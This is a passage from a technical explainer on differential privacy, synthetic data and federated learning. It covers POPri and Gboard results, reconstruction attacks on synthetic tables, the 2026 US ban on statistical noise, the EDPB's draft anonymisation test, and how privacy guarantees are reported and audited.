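$$-\log s\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\Psi(y_w \mid x)}{\Psi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\Psi(y_r \mid x)}{\Psi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\Psi$ is the probability under the model being tuned, $\Psi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, $s$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ sets how closely the new model must stay to the original. The loss falls when tuning raises the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one.

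Using the tenth-ranked answer as the rejected one lowered final accuracy from 68.6% to 66.4%, perhaps because the model learns little from an obviously wrong answer. The second-ranked answer is too close to the first, so noise could easily swap them. Nearest-neighbour votes also worked worse than similarity scores. Most answers got no votes, so the noise often decided which answer was preferred.

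The main tests used abstracts from the biology site bioRxiv and speeches from the American, British and Canadian legislatures, all published after LLaMA-3-8B's training data ended. The table shows how often DistilGPT2 predicted the next token correctly at $\varepsilon = 1$, with every client taking part in every round.

| Training method | bioRxiv | Speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, no private data | 60.6% | 68.4% |
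| DP-FedAvg | 61.7% | 69.2% |
| DP-FTRL | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Private Evolution (PrE-Text) | 66.3% | 70.4% |
| POPri | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Real data without privacy | 72.2% | 74.5% |

On bioRxiv, POPri closed 69% of the gap between using no private data and using private data without privacy protection. It closed 48% of the gap on the speeches. On medical abstracts from PubMed, it reached 29.4% at $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with at most 27.9% for Private Evolution with generators of similar size and 47.6% without privacy protection.

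These gains over federated training are probably larger than a phone maker would see. DP-FedAvg and DP-FTRL ran for only 20 rounds, whereas Google's keyboard models train for thousands. The synthetic methods also benefit from the biology in LLaMA's training data, and the table has no entry for text that LLaMA generates without client feedback. The comparison with Private Evolution is fairer, though POPri's server needs about 40 times as much computing per round.

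It is also unclear how much the feedback helps when there are few clients. Each client's 18,000 scores are clipped, so they average at most 0.0075. With 72,000 clients, an answer's total score is therefore at most about 540 on average, and the noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ has a standard deviation of 19.3. With 1,000 clients, the noise is the same but the average total is at most 7.5. Yet Hou and colleagues report that accuracy hardly depends on the number of clients. The generator may learn something from 1,800 unreliable pairs per round, and comparison with a run that uses random scores would show how much.

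Each speech counts as a client, so $\varepsilon = 1$ protects only a single speech, although the 1,930 speakers gave an average of 69 each (134,000 in total). After each round, the researchers also kept the version of the generator whose output best matched a set of real validation texts, and the stated $\varepsilon$ does not cover the people who wrote those texts.

### Synthetic pretraining for keyboard models

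Gboard combines the methods more simply. The server pretrains a small model on public or synthetic text, then the phones continue training it with differential privacy. Pretraining on public web pages had already raised next-token accuracy from 20.5% to 27.3% at $\varepsilon = 1.77$ in *Can Public Large Language Models Help Private Cross-device Federated Learning?* (2023). Without pretraining, accuracy was 24.5% even at $\varepsilon = 18.71$. For Gboard, Xu and colleagues found that pretraining saved about 1,000 federated rounds.

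Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, made the pretraining text more like what people type on phones. They asked a language model to select web pages on topics people might discuss on their phones, turn some of these pages into conversations, and invent chats between people of different ages on different apps. None of this used private data, so it added no privacy loss.

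Training on the new text raised next-word prediction accuracy from 11.8% to 14.5% in the United States and from 4.4% to 5.3% for English in India, before training on phones began. During private training, the American model reached 17% accuracy after about 600 rounds instead of 1,100. In live tests with equal privacy guarantees, the share of words that users corrected fell by 0.64% in the United States but by only 0.05% in India. Wu and colleagues had not named the country in their prompts and suggest doing so.

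Xu and Zhang write that private training on users' phones is still critical before these models launch. They also describe using small, privately trained keyboard models to give more weight to synthetic examples that resemble real typing. Google then uses the weighted examples to fine-tune the keyboard's much larger proofreading model, which phones could not train directly.

### Apple's synthetic emails

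In April 2025, Apple described how it prepares synthetic data for its email summaries by comparing it with real emails on users' devices. A language model writes a large set of messages, such as an invitation to play tennis, without using any customer's email. Apple sends embeddings of these messages to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares the embeddings with a sample of recent emails and reports the closest match through a system that adds noise. Apple learns which messages match most often overall, and can create variations, such as an invitation to play football, for another round.

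The emails stay on the device, and users can opt out entirely. But in its account, Apple gives neither $\varepsilon$ nor the number of rounds a device may join, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much privacy a user loses in total.

### One budget for the whole pipeline

Suppose a phone maker builds a private generator with $\rho = 0.3$, pretrains a model on the generator's synthetic text, and then trains that model on phones with $\rho = 0.5$. The total privacy loss depends on whose data each stage uses. The table gives this total as $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-6}$, assuming all the noise is Gaussian.

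| Arrangement | Total $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| The same people's data in both stages | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Later training uses only the synthetic text | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Separate groups, for people in the generator's group | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Separate groups, for people in the training group | 0.5 | 4.9 |

If the phones are split into separate groups, training on the second group is post-processing for the first. The company must assign phones to groups by a rule that ignores their data, such as a random number fixed in advance. Someone with a phone in each group has a total privacy loss of 0.8.

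Splitting the privacy budget between the two stages usually works better than splitting the people into separate groups. Suppose each person's total privacy loss is capped at $\rho = 0.8$. All phones could join both stages, with $\rho = 0.5$ for training and $\rho = 0.3$ for building the generator. Using half the phones in each stage with $\rho = 0.8$ instead would make the noise, relative to the signal, 58% larger in training and 22% larger in building the generator. Dividing the phones makes more sense when each stage needs only a fraction of them anyway.

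Indirect uses of private data also count toward the total privacy loss. Wu and colleagues filtered their synthetic text with a privately trained keyboard model, keeping examples to which the model assigned a higher probability after training on phones than before. This filtering adds no further privacy loss because it only uses a finished private model. But if Google pretrained a new model on the filtered text and then trained it privately on the same people's phones, the privacy losses from both rounds of private training would add up. Wu and colleagues did not do this, and they note that it would need special accounting.

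A complete account of privacy loss would also include the measurements that developers use to choose between datasets. Protecting these can require little noise. If 100,000 phones each report an accuracy between 0 and 1, one phone can change the average by at most 0.00001. Allocating $\rho = 0.001$ to that average adds noise of about 0.02 percentage points, far less than the 2.7-point improvement that Wu and colleagues measured in the United States.

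### What small and unusual clients gain and lose

Voting makes it easier for people with slow phones or poor connections to take part. It also prevents clients' models from drifting apart during local training, because clients do not train models. POPri also gives clients with little data more influence. It averages each client's similarity scores over that client's own texts and clips the result, so someone with five messages can count as much as someone with 5,000.

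Clients can only score the texts that the generator produces. Hou and colleagues give the example of a public model that writes only English, while some clients' texts are all in Spanish. Those clients still have to score the English texts, and their feedback may reinforce a model that is useless to them. If they sent gradients instead, they could train the model towards Spanish, though clipping and noise would weaken the effect.

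Because of the noise, a group must also reach a minimum size to influence the vote. Suppose each client has one vote per round on 2,048 candidates, with the noise level POPri used for 20 rounds at $\varepsilon = 1$. The highest total from noise alone would typically be about 65 votes. Twenty people who write in the same rare dialect would therefore go unnoticed even if they all chose the same text, while 100 would stand out. Those 100 people would make up 0.14% of a federation of 72,000 clients but 8% of one with 1,250.

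POPri's scores can favour the majority even without noise. Suppose 90 clients give one answer a similarity of 0.6 and another 0.5, while ten unusual clients give them 0.2 and 0.9. The first answer wins with an average of 0.56 to 0.54, although the ten clients scored the second much higher. With nearest-neighbour votes, the second answer would get 10% of the votes and could appear in about 10% of the synthetic data.

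The PrE-Text results provide little evidence about this problem because Hou and colleagues distributed the texts among clients at random, so no client was unusual. Generating a separate synthetic dataset for each phone would not help much either. A strict client-level guarantee requires each phone's synthetic data to look almost the same as any other phone's, which hides what makes that client different. Training on the phones after synthetic pretraining, as Gboard does, at least lets the model learn things from clients' data that the synthetic data lacks.

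## How do heuristic privacy claims differ from the formal guarantee?

Apple mentions added noise in its account of its synthetic emails but gives no ε. Many organisations say even less. They describe how a system works, or report that it passed some tests, and leave readers to conclude that it is private. Such heuristic claims are often true, and the measures behind them can reduce risk, but the claims don't establish any limit on what an attacker can learn.

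| Claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The data never leave the device | What the updates reveal. A single gradient can contain a patient's exact record. |
| The server sees only sums | What changes in the sum reveal. If the number of yeses rises by one when one person joins, that person answered yes. |
| The records are artificial | Whether the generator copied real ones |
| No synthetic row is too close to a real one | Whether a more distant row still gives away a diagnosis |
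| We removed identifiers, or coarsened or suppressed values | What someone can learn by matching the remaining columns with other data |
| We added noise | How the noise compares with one person's influence, and how often the organisation uses the data |
| Known attacks failed | What other attacks would find |

Noise can fail to protect privacy even when it is as large as the noise used in a formally private method. Suppose a hospital adds a random whole number between −2 and 2 to each count it publishes. This noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, the same as the Laplace noise that gives $\varepsilon = 1$. But if an attacker knows that the true count is 212 if a neighbour is a patient and 211 otherwise, a published figure of 214 reveals that the neighbour is a patient, because a count of 211 could not have produced it. When the count is 212, this happens one time in five. Laplace noise has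 no such cut-off, so the attacker can never rule out either count from the published figure.

Removing identifiers has a different weakness, because someone must decide in advance which columns could identify a person. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to re-identify 87% of Americans. In their own tests on census records, an attacker who knew six facts about a person's behaviour, such as working hours, usually guessed the rest of the record better than one who knew six demographic facts. On health records the demographic facts were more useful, so no fixed list of identifiers would suit both datasets.

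### The distance test

Companies that sell synthetic data often support their privacy claims with similarity scores. A typical score, the distance to the closest record, measures how far each synthetic row is from the most similar real row. The dataset passes if very few or none of the distances are suspiciously small.

Suppose a hospital rejects any dataset with a synthetic row less than 5 units from a real one, where a unit is one year of age or one point of blood pressure. A generator can pass this test by copying every patient and adding 6 to the blood pressure:

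| Real patient (age, blood pressure, HIV test) | Synthetic patient | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 34, 118, negative | 34, 124, negative | 6 |
| 52, 140, positive | 52, 146, positive | 6 |
| 71, 155, negative | 71, 161, negative | 6 |

A neighbour who knows that one of the patients is 52 finds the only synthetic patient of that age and learns the test result.

A stricter version also measures how close the synthetic rows are to real records that were not used to train the generator. This would catch the copying, because the rows are much closer to the training records than to these other records. But if the hospital looks only at an average or a percentile over all rows, one copied patient among 10,000 will hardly affect the score.

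Using the test as a filter can create a leak. A generator that ignores the real data and picks each row at random from 100 possible combinations of values reveals nothing about anyone. But if the hospital draws 10,000 rows from it and deletes every row that matches a real patient, any missing combination must belong to a real patient, because each would otherwise appear about 100 times.

According to Golob and colleagues, Georgi Ganev and Emiliano De Cristofaro found that the similarity scores used to market synthetic data badly understate the privacy risk. Golob and colleagues' own results suggest that scores for how realistic a dataset is are also unreliable guides to that risk. Compared one column at a time, data from TVAE, a neural generator without a formal guarantee, and from MST at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ were almost equally far from the real data, but the same attack scored 24.1 against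 TVAE and 16.0 against MST. At $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$, PrivBayes, a private generator, matched the real columns as closely as a second real sample did, yet it was still safer than three neural generators that matched them much less closely.

Health researchers have begun to test such assumptions on genomes. Reem Al-Saidi's study, a collaboration between the University of Windsor and the Canadian health cohort CanPath, examined artificial genomes from HAPNEST, a program that assembles them from pieces of real ones. CanPath's November account of the test is titled *Synthetic Doesn't Mean Private* (Schaessens Coleman, 2026). Marra (2026) concludes in *How Do We Know Synthetic Data Is Protecting Privacy?* that privacy must be proven and not assumed.

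### What a proof adds

Differential privacy proves an upper bound on how much a release leaks, whereas a successful attack shows only a lower bound. The two bounds can be far apart. If an attack fails on all 1,000 people an auditor tries, the auditor can be 95% confident that it works on fewer than about 0.3% of similar people. In a release about 100,000 patients, the attack could still work on nearly 300 of them, and a different attack might work on more.

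Testing with one kind of attack also misses people who are vulnerable to another. Golob and colleagues found that generators ranked almost identically under membership inference and reconstruction attacks. But for about a third of individual records, only one of the two attacks indicated a risk.

Heuristic protections also have no composition rule. Suppose two hospitals each publish a coarsened table that satisfies k-anonymity with $k = 4$, so every patient shares an age band with at least three others. A 52-year-old woman has attended both hospitals. In the first table, the four patients in her band have HIV, asthma, diabetes and gout. In the second, they have HIV, migraine, a fracture and anaemia. A neighbour who knows that she went to both hospitals for the same illness can infer that she has HIV, because it is the only illness listed for her band in both tables.

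If both hospitals had used differential privacy instead, the sum of their values of ε would still limit what the neighbour could learn. To set such a limit with coarsening, a hospital would have to foresee every other table that might ever cover the same patients.

### Fourteen attacks on thirteen methods

Golob and colleagues tested 14 attacks on tables produced by 13 methods, using five datasets; their attacks won a 2025 contest run by NIST. The attacker uses the released table and a few facts about a person to guess that person's remaining values. The main test used 10,000 census records from the Adult dataset, and the attacker knew each person's age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status.

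The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many hidden values the attacker guesses correctly, with extra weight for rare values. Always guessing the most common value scores about 10. The table shows the results for a random forest, a standard prediction method that the attacker trains on the released data.

| Released table | Attack score |
|---|---|
| MST, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 16.0 |
| MST, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 22.1 |
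| MST, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 24.1 |
| MST, $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ | 25.4 |
| CTGAN, a GAN without privacy noise | 21.2 |
| Rank swapping (exchanges values between real records) | 25.7 |
| Synthpop (predicts one column after another, without privacy noise) | 28.8 |
| TabDDPM, a diffusion model without privacy noise | 38.9 |
| Cell suppression (removes people with rare combinations of values) | 52.3 |

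The method used to produce the table affected the scores much more than the choice of attack did. For any one release, the three best attacks scored within three points of each other. The strongest attack overall, a new one that also uses the relationships between hidden columns, averaged 28.2 across all releases, compared with 26.5 for the random forest. A hospital would therefore gain more from choosing a safer method than an attacker would from inventing a slightly better attack, at least for the kinds of attack tested.

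Cell suppression did worst because it publishes the records of everyone who is not rare unchanged, so an attacker needs to do little more than look people up. Golob and colleagues conclude that de-identified tables are the most exposed and that diffusion is the only type of generator that comes close. On the Adult dataset, that conclusion depends on the cell suppression result, because the random forest attack did less well against rank swapping than against Synthpop or TabDDPM. The evidence against rank swapping is stronger on a set of diabetes records, where one attack scored 83.5 on the swapped table, compared with 75.7 for TabDDPM.

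More records do not always make a release safer. When the diabetes dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 people, the score against cell suppression rose from 58.6 to 87.1. More people shared their combination of values with enough others to escape suppression, so the table contained more of the original records. The score against TabDDPM fell from 75.1 to 47.7, because a model with more examples memorises less about each one.

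Lowering ε reduced the attack score mainly when ε was below about 10. In tests of six differentially private methods on the Adult data, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the average attack score by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the method. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by between −0.9 and 3.4 points. This is probably because these methods can represent only some of the relationships in a table. MST, for example, does not measure more pairs of columns when its privacy budget grows.

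The levelling off was observed for these attacks on these generators and does not show that $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ is safe. The proved limit at that ε is too weak to be meaningful. Other research cited in the paper found that membership inference against MST kept getting stronger up to $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$. The risk that someone will discover who was in the data can therefore grow while a reconstruction score changes by only one or two points.

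### Memorised records and population patterns

An attacker can also make correct guesses about people who were never in the data, for example that a married graduate has a high income. Differential privacy allows such inferences from population patterns, as in the smoking study.

Golob and colleagues tested whether synthetic data reveals more than population patterns by attacking people both inside and outside the training data. The generators used 1,000 census records, and the attacker knew everything about each person except whether their income was high. If the release reveals only population patterns, the attacker should guess income equally well for both groups.

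| Released table | Score for people in the data | Score for other people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST, $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |
| MST, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |

Only the first three differences are clearly larger than chance would explain. Most of what the attacks recovered from the other releases came from patterns in the population, so a reader who saw only the first column would overestimate how much Synthpop exposes its training data. Synthpop and TabDDPM reveal about the same amount about people outside their training data, but TabDDPM reveals much more about people in its training data.

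These results support a moderate defence of heuristic methods. Synthpop has no formal guarantee, yet it produced some of the most realistic data in the study with little sign of memorisation. On Californian housing data, models trained on tables from MST or AIM at $\varepsilon \le 1$ predicted worse than guessing the average, and even at $\varepsilon = 10$ they recovered only about half the usefulness of the real data. Synthpop and TabDDPM kept much more, though attacks on them also succeeded more often. Golob and colleagues also cite a warning by Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer that reconstruction is often harder in practice than in theory. In theory, an attacker can ask many questions and receive accurate answers, whereas a hospital may publish one table of modest size.

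But a difference in risk that is small on average can still be large for some patients. With TabDDPM, people with unusual records faced the most risk, while the differentially private methods spread the risk evenly. A hospital may reasonably accept uncertainty about the risk to patients with unusual records when it shares a Synthpop table with a few supervised researchers, but it has much less reason to accept it when anyone can download the table.

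### The American ban on noise

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) from using "noise infusion" for any statistical product. The binding order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), makes coarsening, such as rounding, grouping or publishing ranges, the preferred way to protect confidentiality. The agencies may suppress figures only as a last resort.

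The ban covers more than differential privacy, which the Census Bureau used for the 2020 census. The bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) also counts record swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that officials still accept synthetic data for purposes such as testing code, but not as the final published product. Random rounding also remains acceptable because it leaves the underlying records unchanged, even though it adds random error to the published figures.

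The order gives accuracy as its main reason, stating that the department's primary objective is to provide "accurate and objective information" and that any use of noise is inconsistent with its policies. Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer said that "indiscriminate use" of noise had undermined confidence in the figures but gave no examples when NPR asked, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). At a conference in August, Census Bureau leaders added that noise changes statistics in ways that are hard to explain to their users. They described the balance between detail, accuracy and confidentiality as a policy question, with accuracy now the priority.

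Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters consider coarsening more transparent and easier to understand. This is a fair point, since anyone can see that a table gives ages in ten-year bands, but few readers know how to allow for Gaussian noise. BEA says that rounding and grouping let it publish more data while protecting companies, although it was about to adopt noise before the order.

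The conservative legal group America First Legal and its allies made a more political and less well-supported argument that differential privacy favoured Democratic-leaning cities over rural areas. The Center Square's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) reports that an analysis by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that noise tended to raise rural counts and lower urban ones. The bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine each state's seats in Congress.

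Critics reply that the agencies must still keep individual answers confidential by law, so banning noise forces them to publish less or expose more. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leading researchers co-signed, shows with an example that coarsening can fail at both. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing any company's number of employees would break the law, so the bureau combines the figures. Suppose it publishes these totals:

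| | Brewing | Bottling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | withheld | withheld | 52 |
| South Bend | withheld | withheld | 41 |
| County | 62 | 31 | |

If the North Bend brewery is a public company that reports 36 employees, anyone can calculate that the town's bottling company has 16, the South Bend brewery 26 and the South Bend bottling company 15. Rounding the totals would make these answers less exact, but it would also put an error in every published figure. Meanwhile, someone thinking of opening a brewery in North Bend still can't find the number they need in the official tables.

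Dwork and her co-signatories attribute the order to political interest and say it bypassed legally required procedures. The scientific objection does not depend on that accusation. Dinur and Nissim's theorem applies to any set of sufficiently accurate answers, so coarsened tables are safe only if the agencies publish few enough of them or make them vague enough.

Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the US Census Bureau chose differential privacy for its practical value, not its elegant mathematics. From 1990 to 2010, the census relied mainly on swapping. The bureau then found that it was fairly easy to reconstruct individual records from the published tables. It compared several remedies and chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics most useful among the options that stopped the attack. The 2020 figures were less accurate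 than those of 2010, and their errors were also easier to see, which angered many users.

This history weakens the case for the order more than it strengthens the census's formal guarantee. Golob and colleagues put the 2020 census's ε at about 19.6, which allows an attacker's odds to grow more than 300-million-fold. In practice, the protection came from noise the bureau had tested against a known attack, so it was partly heuristic too. But the older methods had already failed that kind of test. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, note that the order moves back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the bureau has called insufficient after simulating attacks.

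The loss of detail is already becoming visible. The bureau has indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its largest household survey. Jarosz and colleagues report that officials cited 1980 as the last time the bureau released noise-free data for drawing electoral districts. Those files had less detail on race, no count of voting-age people, and block-level figures for only some areas. John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, who led the move to differential privacy, expects most mapmakers would find such coarsened data unusable. The bureau plans to publish trial tables in mid-2027, which should show how much detail coarsening can preserve.

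### When are synthetic data anonymous in EU law?

European law does not favour or forbid any method. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data, so a hospital can share a synthetic dataset much more freely if it counts as anonymous. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, published a draft test in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The test is whether the information relates to a person and whether someone could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant, though it need not be zero.

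The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data*, the Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data might not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The case concerned comments by shareholders of a failed Spanish bank, which an EU authority had passed to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms. A synthetic dataset could therefore be anonymous for a university but personal for the hospital that made it and still holds the real records.

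The draft offers three criteria for checking a dataset:

- **No record isolation:** no unique combination of values relates to a single person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match the data to other information about the same person.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something specific about a person that could affect them and that does not follow from general knowledge.

A dataset that meets all three criteria is anonymous. One that fails a criterion is not automatically personal data, but it needs a closer look. The draft warns that synthetic data can fail the third criterion, because someone may combine the data with what they already know about a person and learn something new.

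The draft suggests a comparison, closely resembling differential privacy, to judge whether an inference comes from someone's own record. The organisation produces the release twice, once from the full dataset and once without that person's record. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from a pattern in the population rather than from that person's record. For example, a bank can learn from old loan records which customers tend to default and apply that pattern to a new applicant without making the old records personal data.

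A small $\varepsilon$ would be strong evidence of passing this comparison, because it limits the difference for every person and every possible inference. But the law doesn't specify how small $\varepsilon$ must be, and an organisation with a guarantee as weak as $\varepsilon = 8$ would need other evidence. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, notes that the draft does not specify when to use differential privacy, suppression or synthetic data.

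The legal test is stricter than an average attack score because a dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it. An attack can succeed by identifying just one person, but the attacker must have good reason to trust the result. Under the draft, a method that guesses one employee's salary correctly is not effective if it gives no sign of which guess is right. An average difference of 1.6 points, like Synthpop's, therefore cannot show that a dataset is anonymous, because an attacker could still identify a few people with confidence.

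Lawyers and researchers also disagree about which attackers to consider. In SYNTHIA's *Navigating the Grey Zone*, Vibeke Binz Vallevik and Serena Elizabeth Marshall of the risk-management company DNV propose judging synthetic health data by an attacker's opportunity, motivation and effort. They argue that such data need only be "anonymous enough" and that uncertainty about the threshold discourages hospitals from sharing. The EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and people can be identified by accident. But it allows organisations to weigh the value of identifying someone against the cost.

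The EDPB expects AI agents to make it quicker and cheaper to run attacks and to gather the outside information they need, and it recommends that organisations periodically reassess anonymous data. If identification becomes reasonably likely, the data become personal again, and whoever is using them must comply with the GDPR. The guidelines may still change, since the draft was open for public comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

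## Can a stated guarantee be wrong or misleading?

A stated ε can mislead even when it was calculated correctly, because a single pair of ε and δ leaves out much of what determines an attacker's success. It can also be false if the software has a bug or the organisation did something its analysis didn't account for.

### Why a larger ε can be more private

Suppose two hospitals publish statistics with Gaussian noise, one stating $\varepsilon = 6$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and the other $\varepsilon = 8$ at $\delta = 10^{-9}$. Kulynych, in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, points out that the first is less private, although its smaller ε makes it look safer. A Gaussian mechanism satisfies a range of (ε, δ) pairs, and its ε rises as δ falls. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the second hospital's ε would be only about 5.7. Mismatched δ values are common because analysts usually choose δ based on dataset size.

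Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, recommend reporting Gaussian differential privacy instead. Its definition compares a procedure's output with one number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is μ if a given person is in the data and 0 if not. The procedure satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ if detecting the person from its output is at least as hard for an attacker as detecting them from that number.

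The best attack accuses the person whenever the number exceeds some threshold. Its false positive rate (FPR) is how often it accuses someone who is absent, and its true positive rate (TPR) is how often it detects someone who is present. Setting the threshold to give a chosen FPR leads to the bound

$$\text{TPR} \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \mu\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For Gaussian noise, μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise, which equals $\sqrt{2\rho}$.

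| μ | Approximate ε at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | At 1% FPR | At 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 22% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 39% |
| 2 | 10 | 14% | 37% | 76% |

The two hospitals have μ of 1.31 and 1.26, so their privacy differs only slightly, and the one with the higher ε has the stronger privacy.

Google's 2022 keyboard model for Spain shows how much a single $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair can leave out. All its noise was Gaussian, so we can treat the whole training run as one Gaussian mechanism, and its $\rho$ of 0.81 gives $\mu = 1.27$. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker can therefore detect at most $\Phi(-2.326 + 1.273) \approx 15\%$ of the phones that took part. On its own, the published pair, $\varepsilon = 8.9$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$, guarantees only that the attacker detects at most 99.99%. The same pair also holds for randomised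 response that sends each person's true answer 99.99% of the time.

The odds and the detection rate measure different things. The exact formula gives this model an ε of about 8.5, so an attacker's odds could grow about 4,900-fold. But fewer than one training run in a billion would produce a model that revealing. The bound with μ takes into account how rare such models are.

A single μ usually describes DP-SGD well. In one image-classification example with $\varepsilon = 8$, Gomez and colleagues found that reporting μ misstated the attacker's error rates by about 0.1 percentage points, while reporting ε and δ misstated them by nearly 22. But μ describes randomised response poorly, and a procedure that occasionally publishes someone's full record has no finite μ, however small its δ. Where μ fits badly, Gomez and colleagues suggest publishing the full curve of error rates or the tightest guarantee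 available.

### From membership to other attacks

Patients may care less about whether someone can detect their presence in a dataset than about what else an attacker can find out. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved that one bound covers three further risks: singling a person out, guessing a hidden attribute and reconstructing a record. If an attacker would succeed with probability $b$ without the release, then with Gaussian noise the probability after seeing it is at most

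$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(b) + \mu\big).$$

This is the membership formula with the baseline $b$ in place of the false positive rate. It holds even if the attacker knows every other record. For the Spanish keyboard model, an attacker's chance of guessing a secret could rise from 1% to at most 15%. The largest possible increase for any baseline is 48 percentage points, from 26% to 74%.

Kulynych and colleagues applied the result to the state-level tables of the 2020 US census, which have $\varepsilon = 10.6$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. Under the standard conversion from ε, an attacker's success could rise by more than 99 percentage points. An earlier, more careful method lowers that limit to 73 points, and theirs lowers it to 52. A limit of 52 points is still weak, and it covers only part of the census. For the census algorithm as a whole, Gomez and colleagues calculated $\mu = 2.70$, which allows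 an increase of 82 points.

Better accounting can also improve accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to classify sentences by sentiment while limiting the worst-case increase in reconstruction risk to 15 points. With their bound, they could meet that limit with about 20% less noise than the earlier method required, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

An organisation can make a risk look small by its choice of baseline. With a baseline of 1 in 10,000, the Spanish model's bound is 0.7%, but at another baseline the same model allows a 48-point increase. Kulynych and colleagues warn about this, but one of their own examples could also mislead. They report that the census release improves the accuracy of guesses about a disease affecting 1 person in 10,000 by less than 0.001 points. Guessing "healthy" for everyone is already right 99.99% of the time, so even an attacker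 who knew every diagnosis could gain only 0.01 points.

### How an audit works

All these bounds assume that the software does what its designers analysed. An audit tests that assumption by attacking the software under conditions that favour the attacker:

1. The auditor designs a record that should be easy to detect, called a canary.
2. The auditor runs the procedure many times with the canary in the data and many times without it.
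3. An attack guesses from each output whether the canary was present.
4. The auditor turns the attack's success rates into a lower bound on ε.

The last step follows from the definition of differential privacy, which requires $\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$ for every attack. Hence

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}} .$$

If an attack detects the canary 30% of the time with 1% false positives, ε is at least $\ln 30 \approx 3.4$. A developer who had claimed $\varepsilon = 1$ would need to look for a bug.

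These rates are estimates. If they came from 1,000 runs with the canary and 1,000 without, 95% confidence intervals for the two rates would support only $\varepsilon \ge 2.7$. Even an attack that made no mistakes in those runs could show only that $\varepsilon \ge 5.6$, and it would need about 81,000 runs of each kind to show that $\varepsilon \ge 10$. That many runs would be infeasible for a large neural network.

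Auditors can save time by planting many canaries in a single training run and counting how many the attack identifies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers on auditing, looking for audits that need only a run or two, leave the software unmodified and produce an estimate close to the true ε. It found audits with all three properties only for simple mechanisms, such as adding Gaussian noise to a number. Two audits of federated training needed just one run, but both had to intervene in the training process and still underestimated ε.

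An audit that uses a weak attack can miss privacy leakage. In *What do you want from theory alone?*, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024) audited MST, the generator that measures a tree of column pairs, at $\varepsilon = 4$. An attacker who saw the fitted model showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 3.10, but one who saw only the synthetic rows got a lower bound of zero, which alone would have given an auditor no evidence of leakage.

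### The 2026 audit of MST and AIM

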